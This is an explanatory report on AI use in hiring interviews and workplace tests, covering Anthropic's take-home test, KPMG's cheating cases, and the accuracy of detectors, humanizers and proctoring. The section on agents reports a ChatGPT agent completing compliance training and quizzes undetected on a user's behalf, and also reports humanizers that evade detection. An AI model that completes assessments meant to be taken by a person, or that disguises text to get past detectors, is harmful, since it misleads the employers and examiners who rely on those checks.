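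- Canva, which makes design software, expects many of its engineering applicants to use AI, as Canva's *Yes You Can Use AI in Our Interviews* explains. In 2025 it replaced an interview on computer science fundamentals with an AI-assisted one, according to *A proposal* (2026), an essay on hiring junior engineers.
- Meta replaced one of its two on-site coding interviews with an AI-assisted one and kept the other free of AI. Interviewers judge the same four competencies in both, according to the coaching company Hello Interview.

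Meta argued in an internal memo, quoted in CIOTechOutlook's *Meta Lets Candidates Use AI in Interviews, Reflects SV Trend*, that its new interview format was closer to the real job and "also makes LLM-based cheating less effective". The second claim is true, since using the assistant no longer breaks a rule. But a working program written with the assistant's help doesn't show how much the applicant understands, so the interviewer still has to find that out. Thawar tries to do so by asking applicants about the generated code. The monitoring company Datadog likewise expects applicants to answer questions live about their take-home work. Meta's pairing also lets interviewers see when someone does well with the assistant but badly without it.

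The trading firm Jane Street has changed its interviews more cautiously. In summer 2026, it began testing interviews for student applicants that involve software design, checking code and working with AI, but most of its interviews are still conventional and free of AI. Jane Street says in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* that it is looking for good instincts about software and does not need an AI model to assess them.

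Many employers still ban AI entirely. The testing company CoderPad found in 2026 that 34% of hiring leaders did not allow it in interviews or assessments. Demir (2026) quotes this figure in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* and notes that it comes from a vendor's survey. Demir thinks employers should test applicants with the tools they will use at work, but applicants must still understand the code.

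### Does either approach predict job performance?

No published study seems to have compared people's scores in AI-assisted interviews, or in the revived in-person ones, with how well they later did the job. *A proposal*, which argues for replacing the coding interview, concedes that nobody yet claims to have a solution.

Older research suggests that interviews predict job performance better when they are structured, meaning that interviewers ask everyone the same questions and mark the answers to an agreed standard. *A proposal* cites a 2022 analysis by Sackett and colleagues, who put the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for about 18% and 4% of the variation in performance. Romaniuk warns against treating these figures as settled, because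 researchers have already revised earlier estimates substantially, and notes that few studies have examined how software employers apply such findings. The figures also don't show whether applicants should have an AI assistant.

In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped asking applicants to do coding interviews. In *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026), he writes that these interviews used to be a "weak but useful predictor" but no longer work. He argues that Claude is now better than people at small coding challenges, and that the most effective people on his teams succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests.

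Rieseberg knows his teams, but his observations do not show that the interviews had stopped working. If an employer hires only people who did well in a coding interview, its staff will differ little in skill, and their scores may have little to do with their success even if rejected applicants would have done much worse. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A test can also remain useful for comparing people after a machine beats them at it, provided the skill it measures still helps them do the job. Rieseberg's evidence on that point is his experience of junior engineers who outpace better coders.

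The decision applied only to Rieseberg's team. Anthropic still asks applicants not to use Claude in live interviews or take-home tests unless told otherwise. TechSpot reports that Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement for the interview he dropped. For now, he looks through applicants' portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and clear thinking, which is less structured than the interview was.

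### Anthropic's take-home test

Another Anthropic team, which makes the company's software run faster on its AI chips, kept its test and spent two years trying to stay ahead of Claude. Hume, a lead on the team, needed to hire engineers quickly in November 2023 and spent two weeks designing a take-home task. More than 1,000 applicants have since completed it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

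Hume wrote a program that simulates an imaginary AI chip and gave applicants slow code to run on it. They had four hours to speed up the code by getting the chip to do more things at once. Their score was the number of clock cycles the code took, so lower was better. The task was deep enough that even strong applicants would not finish everything, so the scores could separate good engineers from excellent ones. Applicants could use AI, as they would at work. Hume expected that AI could not completely solve a longer problem, which would leave people room to show their own skill.

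The test seemed to identify good engineers. One early applicant scored far above everyone else and, soon after joining, found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little besides their scores to recommend them. These are anecdotes about people who were hired, but they connect scores to later work, which most accounts of coding interviews don't do.

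By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then produced a faster solution within the time limit than almost any human had.

For the **second version**, Hume had Claude Opus 4 work on the problem, found where it began to struggle, and made that the new starting point. He also added features to the imaginary chip and removed a part that Claude had already solved. He cut the time limit to two hours to make scheduling easier. This version rewarded clever ideas more than the amount of code written, and it worked for several months.

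The test failed when Hume tried it on Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the pass mark in under an hour and then stopped, wrongly concluding, as most people do, that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what score was achievable, it found the trick it had missed, and by the two-hour mark it had matched the best human score. The person who set that score had also relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

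Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and wanted people to be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have at work. Others proposed requiring applicants to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. But people typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while Claude was already improving the code, so Hume feared that an applicant's best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

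**The first attempt at a third version** used a harder problem from Hume's own work: rearranging data on a chip without causing memory delays. Claude helped build the new test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead of the data, an approach that had not occurred to Hume. He changed the problem to rule this out, and Claude seemed stuck for a while, but it solved the new version when given more time to think. Hume later blamed the choice of subject, since many engineers had struggled with similar problems and Claude's training data probably contained plenty of their solutions.

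The version Anthropic adopted consists of puzzles inspired by a series of programming games. Applicants write very short programs with a tiny, awkward instruction set that no real chip would use. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew less about the puzzles than Hume could still beat the model. The test provides no debugging tools, so applicants have to decide whether to build some, with AI if they like. Early scores matched the quality of applicants' past work, though Hume did not yet have evidence about how they performed once hired.

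Time was a large part of the human disadvantage. Anthropic published the original problem as an open challenge, with these scores for comparison:

| Solver | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a casual session, roughly equal to the best human in 2 hours | Not stated | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extra computing power | 2 hours | 1,579 |
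| Claude Opus 4.5 with extra computing power | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with an improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 |

As of January 2026, the fastest human solution, produced without a time limit, was still well ahead of all of these. A test lasting several days might therefore have separated the best engineers from Claude for longer, but few applicants would take it. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so Opus 4.5's difficulty with the puzzles is weak evidence that they still work.

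Hume regrets losing the realism of the original, which "may be a luxury we no longer have". The puzzles were hard for Claude because they were unlike anything in its training data, but this also made them unlike the job. A recruiter can accept less realism because the subject of a hiring test does not matter much, as long as the test reveals general ability. An examiner who wants to know whether an engineer understands a particular piece of software has to ask about that software. If Claude wrote it, Claude may also be more familiar with it than the engineer is.

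## Do employees use AI on tests they are told to take alone?

Employers also test people they have already hired, usually with a short online quiz at the end of a training course. There is little good evidence on how often employees use AI in these quizzes. The most detailed evidence comes from an accounting firm that monitors its staff, and from two researchers who needed programmers to work without AI and found that many used it anyway.

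### The KPMG partner

In July 2025, a partner at KPMG Australia, one of the country's "big four" accounting firms, took an internal training course about AI. The partner was also a registered company auditor, a role that Australia's corporate regulator subjects to strict rules. The course had an open-book test and recommended downloading a reference manual, which KPMG let staff consult but not upload to an AI tool. The partner uploaded the manual and used the tool to answer a question, according to The Australian Financial Review's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (2026).

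KPMG's monitoring detected this in August. The firm fined the partner more than A$10,000 (about US$7,000) in future income and asked them to redo the test, as International Accounting Bulletin reported.

The rule against using AI has a purpose even though the partner was free to read the same manual. Passing an open-book test doesn't show that someone remembers the material, but it does show that they can find the right passage and apply it to the question, unless an AI tool did both for them.

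The partner's case was one of 28 that KPMG found between July 2025 and February 2026, and the other 27 involved staff at or below manager level. Staff had also cheated widely on the firm's internal tests between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Ho reported in *U.S. Audit Regulator Sanctions Three Foreign KPMG Affiliates* (2022) that US regulators found staff at KPMG's Colombian firm had shared answers during the same years.

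KPMG Australia has around 10,000 staff and monitors over 20,000 internal tests a year. In the seven and a half months when it found the 28 cases of AI use, it would have monitored roughly 12,500 tests, so it caught someone in about one test in every 450. Staff may have used AI more often than that, because the monitoring presumably covers the firm's own computers and network and would miss an employee who photographed a question with a personal phone. If staff had used AI in 5% of the tests, there would have been about 625 cases, and KPMG would have caught fewer than one in 20.

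Andrew Yates, then the firm's chief executive, said KPMG found people using AI against its policy "as soon as we introduced monitoring" in 2024. KPMG then ran an education campaign and began blocking access to AI during tests, but still found the 28 cases. A company that doesn't monitor its tests could have as much cheating and report none.

Australia relies heavily on accountants to report themselves. Those who break the rules are supposed to tell their professional body. Their firm has to inform the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, only if that body makes a disciplinary finding. The partner self-reported, and Chartered Accountants ANZ opened an investigation.

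KPMG says it told ASIC about the matter voluntarily. But ASIC told Greens senator Barbara Pocock that the firm had filed no report before December 2025, when a newspaper column revealed that a handful of first-year staff had used AI to collude on training. ASIC then contacted KPMG and learned that a partner was involved too. Pocock called the self-reporting system "a joke", and an ASIC commissioner told a Senate hearing that the case showed the limits of the regulator's powers over the big firms.

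KPMG promised to check that staff report themselves, and to publish the number of AI cheating cases with its annual results. The August press release announcing those results (KPMG Australia, 2026) doesn't include the number, though the firm may have published it elsewhere.

### Programmers told not to use AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less about an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, when an AI assistant helps them use it. They recruited programmers through crowdwork platforms, websites where people do short paid jobs. One group had an assistant for the coding tasks and a control group did not. Everyone then had to take a quiz on the library without AI.

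Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before their main trial, in which the group with the assistant did worse on the quiz. In the first two pilots, many people in the control group used AI anyway, on the quiz as well as the coding.

| Pilot | Participants | Platform | Precaution | Control group using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | First | Instructions not to use AI | 35% |
| B | 107 | First | Stricter warnings | About 25% |
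| C | 20 | Second | Screen recording | None seen |
| D | 20 | Second | Screen recording | None seen |

The coding platform's records revealed AI use by showing when participants had copied the instructions or pasted in code. Some participants also admitted using AI. Anyone who typed out an answer from a second device would probably have gone undetected, so the true shares of participants who used AI may be higher.

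The stricter warnings may not have helped. Shen and Tamkin do not give the size of the control groups in the pilots, but if half the participants in each pilot were controls, the fall was from about seven people in 20 to about 13 in 53. That difference could easily arise by chance.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for the change after pilot B. If a quarter of control participants had still been using AI, the chance of seeing none among the 20 or so in pilots C and D would have been about 0.3%. However, the researchers changed the platform and began recording screens at the same time, so the pilots cannot show how much of the improvement came from recording. The second platform may have had more honest workers, and some participants may have used AI on a phone, which a screen recording would not show.

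Instructions alone are a weak safeguard, because honest people will follow them but the examiner can't tell who did. Without the records of copying and pasting, Shen and Tamkin would have had a set of scores that looked ordinary, even though some were partly the work of an AI model.

The recordings from pilot C also showed a problem unrelated to AI. Participants were scrolling between questions and using code in some to guess the answers to others. The researchers then split the quiz over several pages so that questions on the same page did not contain clues to each other's answers.

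Employees could use AI more or less often than crowdworkers do. Crowdworkers have no job to lose, whereas the KPMG partner lost over A$10,000 and faced an investigation. But employees may also have more to gain from passing. Shen and Tamkin paid participants in the main trial $150 regardless of score. If they paid the pilot participants the same way, people used AI on the quiz even though a good result earned them nothing extra.

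### Agents that take the whole course

The KPMG partner had to read the question, but an *AI agent*, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can open a course in a web browser, click through the pages and answer the quiz while the employee does something else.

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent mode, the compliance training company Ethena tried using the agent to complete such training. HR Brew's *Are AI agents taking your employee compliance trainings?* (2025) reports that, with a simple prompt, the agent completed training from several vendors, including Ethena, without human help or detection. Radical Compliance's *Using AI Agents to Cheat on Training* describes a video of the agent taking an anti-harassment course. The agent waited for a clip to load, played it and answered the questions, changing one answer from "no" to "yes" before submitting it.

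Ethena has a commercial interest in the subject. The demonstration is good evidence that agents could complete such courses, but neither account gives a success rate. Ethena thought at the time that few employees were using agents this way. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so failures in 2025 would be weak evidence of what they can do now.

Demonstrations on university platforms suggest the same. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes one by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent logged in to the learning platform Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

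Some agents refuse. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three of them on an online survey in February 2026. Google's Gemini agent declined in all 90 trials because the consent form required authentic human responses. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in seven of 30 attempts, and each time selected the option that it could not guarantee it would not use AI. This was a survey rather than a training course, but a written rule seems to have worked better on Gemini than on the programmers in pilot B. An employee whose agent refuses can still try another.

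Course providers disagree about what they can block:

- Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) states that no learning platform can reliably detect an agent by itself, because the agent uses the student's own account and its activity looks like the student's.
- Instructure, which makes Canvas, told The Verge that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents".
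- One well-known training company, which Radical Compliance does not name, was confident that it could identify AI-generated answers and that its courses were probably too complicated for an agent. It offered no test results.
- Ethena's chief technology officer advises employers not to concentrate on technical prevention, since agents will adapt faster than the controls.

Blackboard wants the companies that make agents to attach a cryptographic signature to every request an agent sends to a website. A platform could then recognise the agent immediately. But this works only if those companies cooperate, and an agent without a signature would still look like a person.

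Employers may be better placed than universities to prevent the use of AI agents on tests. Gore and Burrett (2025), in *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity*, say that an institution can prevent it only if it controls the student's device or the whole network. They also suggest *lockdown browsers*, which block access to the rest of the computer during a test. Many employers issue and manage their staff's laptops, while few universities control their students'. An employer could make a course available only on those laptops and block agents from running on them, though staff could still type the questions into a phone.

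### Why employees do it

The best-known survey figure on how many employees use AI on tests they are told to take alone is unreliable. Moodle, which makes learning software, announced in January 2025 that 52% of American employees used AI to complete mandatory training. *Over half (52%) of American employees have used AI* (Karmali, 2025) breaks this down into 21% who used it for difficult questions, 19% for parts of questions and 12% who had it take the entire training. These add up to exactly 52%, so anyone who chose more than one answer may have been counted more than once.

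Six months later, Achour (2025), who works at Moodle, put the share at 20% in *What Workplaces Miss When They Panic About AI Tools*. That number appears to come from the same survey. Neither figure shows how many people broke a rule, because some employers may have allowed AI.

Employees may use AI on these tests because they see no point in the training. In Moodle's survey, a quarter said that it had little impact, was not worth their time and did not prepare them for their jobs. Nearly half sped up the videos or let them play while doing something else. Achour and Ethena both conclude that employers should offer better courses, which their companies sell. Their explanation is still plausible, because an employee who sees a quiz as a formality loses nothing they value by letting an AI tool take it. If it is right, staff should cheat less on tests they consider worthwhile.

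Time pressure could also lead employees to use AI on these tests. Moodle reports that 24% of employees had more work than time to do it, but it lists this as a cause of burnout and does not connect it to using AI in training. Shen and Tamkin's pilots are more suggestive. In the main trial, participants were told to finish the coding as fast as they could and were paid a flat amount, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per hour. If the pilots worked the same way, participants could use AI to earn the same money in less time.

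People may also turn to AI out of habit. Yates blamed "the everyday use of these tools" for some of the breaches at KPMG, The Irish Times reported in *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). Giving an assistant a long manual and asking it a question is ordinary office work outside a test. Melanie Naranjo, Ethena's head of personnel, told HR Brew that cheating feels less like breaking the rules when it takes so little effort. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because the stricter warnings in pilot B should have worked much better if people were merely forgetting the rule.

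No AI company seems to have published figures on how its own staff behave in such tests, so applying these motives to them is inference. Habit is probably a stronger motive at these companies than almost anywhere else. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to know what a program does will often ask Claude, and would have to stop doing that for an hour during a comprehension check. Time pressure is probably a motive too, because staff have so much AI-written code to review.

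Whether employees would see the test as pointless depends on what it asks. Engineers may take questions about a system they are responsible for more seriously than an anti-harassment quiz, especially if they worry about AI risk themselves. But those who think people no longer need to read code may consider even a well-designed test a waste of time. If a product launch depended on the result, engineers would also have a reason to cheat that the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilots did not have.

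## Can detectors or proctoring keep AI help out of a test?

Some people will use AI in a test even if the rules forbid it. An organisation can try to prevent this during the test, or look for signs of it in the finished answers. Checking afterwards is cheaper and doesn't disturb anyone, so it would be the obvious choice if markers or software could reliably recognise AI's work.

### What markers notice

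The best-known test of markers took place at the University of Reading in England in summer 2023. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) obtained university accounts for 33 invented psychology students. They used the accounts to submit 63 scripts by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for take-home exams in five undergraduate modules. The markers received these scripts among 1,134 real ones, and nobody had told them about the study.

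The researchers did little to disguise the scripts. They used one standard prompt for each type of exam and did not edit GPT-4's wording. The markers had guidance on spotting misconduct, and nearly all knew that students might use ChatGPT, but the exam software had no AI detector. The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, leaving 94% unflagged, and mentioned AI in only two of the four cases. All four were sets of short answers, and none of the 17 essays raised suspicion.

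On average, the AI scripts scored about five percentage points above the real students, or just over half a degree class. The AI scripts did worse than the students in one module, a final-year course with only three AI scripts. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, which would make the comparison less clear. For the same reason, the study can't show how often markers wrongly suspect honest work.

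GPT-4 is long out of date, and markers have since had three years to get used to AI writing. Newer studies still give little reason to rely on their judgment:

- In a proof-based university course, all but one of the graders said they could not tell AI answers from students' answers, even after learning which were which, according to *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025).
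- Medical school assessors identified the source of an answer correctly 36 times out of 68, or 53%, in *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*. They recognised nine of the 20 AI answers.
- Markers gave student essays an average of 66.2 and AI essays 66.4 in a set used by *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), so the marks offered no clue either.

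University admissions staff did somewhat better in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). Five officers at an American public policy programme each read up to 100 essays, half of them probably written by AI, and rated how likely each was to be AI's work. Given one essay of each kind, they would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. Unlike Reading's markers, who were just marking, these officers knew they were looking for AI.

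The officers' suspicions were still often wrong. Of the essays they thought were more likely written by AI than by a person, the commercial detector GPTZero classified only 68% as AI-generated. The officers also rated the quality of suspected essays lower, even after the researchers adjusted for how good the essays were. An honest applicant whose writing happens to resemble AI's could therefore lose marks without being told of the suspicion or getting a chance to answer it.

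### How detectors work

An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. Many detectors rely on the fact that these models write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an example from Scarfe and colleagues, "mat" is far more likely than "neutrino" to follow "the cat sat on the". A detector can run a finished text through a language model to measure how surprising each word is. The overall surprise is called *perplexity*, and it tends to be low for AI text. Some detectors also measure *burstiness*, which is how much the surprise or the sentence structure varies across the text.

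*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. The simplest calculate statistics such as perplexity directly. *Zero-shot* detectors make more elaborate comparisons, such as between the probabilities two models assign to the text. Classifiers learn to tell human writing from AI writing by training on large collections of both. Among commercial products, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, according to the research group Epoch AI.

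Whatever the method, the detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more honest text. The score is also easy to misread. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and asks what the number means. It could be the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-generated. A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied, but an AI detector offers no such evidence to check, as Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*.

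### How accurate they are

Early detectors deserved their poor reputation. OpenAI withdrew its own after it recognised only 26% of AI text. The best commercial products are now much better, and three evaluations since August 2025 have produced fairly consistent results.

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write matching ones. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers. It compared these passages with AI ones written from prompts that either simply named a topic or asked the model to imitate a particular author. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 abstracts of academic papers and had Google's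 Gemini 3 Flash rewrite them or write new ones from the papers.

| Evaluation | Measure | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, at a score of 0.5 | Human text flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | AI text missed, depending on the model | 1–3% | 0.3–3% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI | Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| | Plain AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| | AI imitations of an author missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
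| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts from 2013–15 flagged | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| | New AI abstracts missed | 3% | 15–16% | Not tested |

A detector that raises no false alarms in a study may still flag some honest work. Even with no false alarms in 495 independent passages, the true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%, and Epoch's passages were not fully independent because each author supplied five. None of the three collections contains exam scripts, and people writing quickly under pressure about something they half understand may write differently from published authors.

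The admissions study is more relevant because it covers ordinary applicants. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on the essays from nearly 7,500 applications made between 2020 and 2025. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. By 2025, GPTZero confidently classified at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, although all of them had signed a statement that they had not used AI. Recent progress therefore favours examiners when the text is plain AI output of a few hundred words or more.

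Detection becomes much less useful when the rules allow some AI help. Karr's team gave Gemini the human-written abstracts and asked it to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The team likens this polishing to the editing that many guidelines permit. That is a little generous, since the prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, and a student who used AI only to correct punctuation might be flagged less often. But the ideas still came from the people who wrote the original abstracts. If a mark is supposed to measure what a student understands, a flag on a polished essay is very weak evidence that the mark is wrong.

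Pangram also flagged 15% of the untouched abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or their prose may look more like AI's. The data can't show which explanation is right, and a university investigating such flags would face the same uncertainty.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

The most quoted evidence of bias against non-native speakers is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays they had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, as Schnell recounts, and 89 essays triggered at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. The same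 detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words, which makes their prose more predictable, and several of those detectors treated predictability as a sign of AI.

This finding no longer applies to every detector. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. The finding may not hold in every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech are on average less predictable than essays by native speakers.

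Free detectors remain risky. Park and colleagues tested 13 openly available ones on documents from an English editing service, whose clients are academics writing in a second language. On documents from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing service. The study also had no native writers for comparison, so it does not directly measure bias against second-language writers. It does show that the choice of detector can matter more than what the student did.

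Autistic writers have reported similar problems. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was small but statistically significant. The detector is now obsolete, and nobody seems to have checked current commercial products in the same way.

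### Humanizers

A *humanizer* is a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Monthly rankings now compare 11 to 14 of them, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026).

A detector's success against one humanizer is poor evidence of how it will do against the next. In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas put AI passages through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed at least 96% of the rewritten text. The two studies also used different kinds of writing, so the results don't prove that Pangram got worse. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) had already found that three other detectors recognised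 only between 52% and 71% of AI text after one "humanize" rewrite.

Humanizers may change a number, drop a name or alter a quotation, so a humanized exam answer might evade the detector but lose marks for being wrong. Karr's team did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still meant the same thing.

Rewriting can also cause detectors to flag honest people's work. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes an experiment that set each of nine open detectors to flag 1% of human documents, then paraphrased the human documents. The false positive rate rose to 14% for the detector Binoculars and to 20% for another, but hardly changed for some others. Karr's team concludes that a student who openly polishes an essay with AI is more likely to face sanctions than one who generates all of it and humanizes it.

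### How many flags are wrong?

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations, because honest scripts usually far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose AI wrote 90 of 1,000 scripts, in line with the 9% of students who admit in surveys to cheating with it, and a detector catches 80% of those scripts. It flags 72 AI scripts and misses 18. The number of honest scripts it also flags depends on its false positive rate, which applies to the other 910.

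| False positive rate | Honest scripts flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 72.9 | 1% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 81.1 | 11% |
| 5% | 45.5 | 117.5 | 39% |

In general, if *p* is the share of scripts that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

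The detector may be advertised as 99% accurate on human writing, yet one in nine of the students it flags would still be innocent. A disciplinary panel that treats a flag as near-proof of guilt is wrongly assuming that because only 1% of honest scripts get flagged, only 1% of flagged scripts are honest.

Humanizers make this worse because they remove correct flags and leave the false ones. If all 90 AI users humanized their scripts and the detector caught 4% of those scripts, it would correctly flag fewer than four. With a 1% false positive rate, it would still flag about nine honest scripts, so 72% of flags would be wrong.

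The risk to an honest student also builds up over a degree. With a 1% false positive rate, a student who submits 30 scripts has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because detectors react to a student's writing style. Most students would then have a lower risk, while a few would be flagged repeatedly.

In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for their assignments. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Nobody can verify these reports, and some of the accusations probably came from a teacher's hunch rather than a detector. Chambers and Kelley also describe an autistic student who was wrongly accused by her professor and thought her "formulaic" style was the reason. An autistic professor they describe was accused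 of having AI write their emails.

Many universities have decided against detectors. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari examined, 23 took a position on them. Sixteen rejected them, five allowed them only as one indicator among others, one required them, and one favoured preventing AI use with locked-down software. What university staff do may differ from these official positions. In a 2024 survey, two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. GPTZero, which makes a detector, has advised against using its results to punish students.

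These decisions made good sense when detectors were wrong about most TOEFL essays. The newer results weaken the argument about false positives, at least for the best products, but strengthen the argument about evasion. It is still reasonable to treat a flag as a reason to ask the student for drafts and an explanation of the work, as Karr and colleagues recommend.

### Answers too short to examine

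Everything so far concerns essays and other long passages. Many tests of understanding, including most workplace quizzes, don't ask for any.

A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so an AI detector has no wording to analyse. Testing companies look at other signs, such as someone finishing a half-hour test in under ten minutes, but a person who knows the subject well may also be quick.

A short explanation is only slightly better, because each word gives a detector only a little statistical evidence. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, suggests a minimum of 300 words, while the short answers at Reading had a limit of 200. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero missed 10% to 17% of the blog posts and reviews that Claude Opus 4 wrote when the passages were under 50 words, compared with 3% to 5% in the same genres overall. Pangram still did well on these short passages, while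 Originality.ai wouldn't score some of them.

Blog posts and reviews leave room for style, however, and test answers often don't. If the engineer who approved a filter for training data is asked what happens to a document in an unidentified language, they might write, "The filter discards it without warning." Claude might well write the same sentence, because there are few ways to put it. A detector also analyzes only the wording. An engineer who gets the explanation from an assistant and puts it in their own words has written the text themselves, but may not understand it.

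### Watching the test

Preventing AI use during the test avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on recognising AI-written text, but each method can miss some kinds of AI use.

| Method | What it observes or controls | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-down browser | Other programs and websites on the test computer | Any other device |
| Webcam and microphone | The candidate's face, part of the room and sounds | Whatever is outside the picture, and why a candidate looks away |
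| Screen recording | What appears on the recorded screen | Other devices, and some software that recordings don't capture |
| Supervisor in the room | Behaviour, desks and visible devices | Devices that look like ordinary objects |

The first three rows describe *remote proctoring*, in which software, a distant supervisor or both watch a candidate who may be at home. Its main weakness is that the candidate controls the room. An employer that controls the computer solves only part of the problem, as KPMG's monitoring showed. Combining the methods helps because a webcam may catch a second device that a locked browser can't block, but gaps remain.

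Screen sharing has become less reliable too. SHRM Labs' *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* describes tools that show AI answers to a job applicant without anything unusual appearing on the screen shared with the interviewer. The article relies on an executive at Testlify, which sells skills tests and so has a reason to stress the weaknesses of other companies' methods. But if such tools work as described, a clean recording is weaker evidence of honest work than it used to be. That also casts some doubt on the earlier finding that crowdworkers showed no AI use once researchers began recording their screens.

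A good test of remote proctoring would resemble the Reading study. Researchers would place known cheats among honest candidates and count how many of each the proctors flagged. Exam organisations rarely publish such tests, so outsiders have to infer how well proctoring works from the organisations' decisions and the occasional statistic.

### The retreat from remote exams

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body with more than 500,000 students, withdrew most of its remote exams in March 2026. Candidates can still sit exams remotely in countries with no exam centre, and a diploma in sustainability remains available remotely everywhere, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*.

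The page cites evolving technology as the reason and does not mention AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that the sophistication of cheating systems was outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student told the newspaper that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that ACCA saw the rise of AI as a "tipping point".

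The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) followed in August 2026 with the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Almost all candidates now take its multiple-choice section at a test centre. Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* lists exceptions for people who live far from a centre and for certain medical or disability-related needs.

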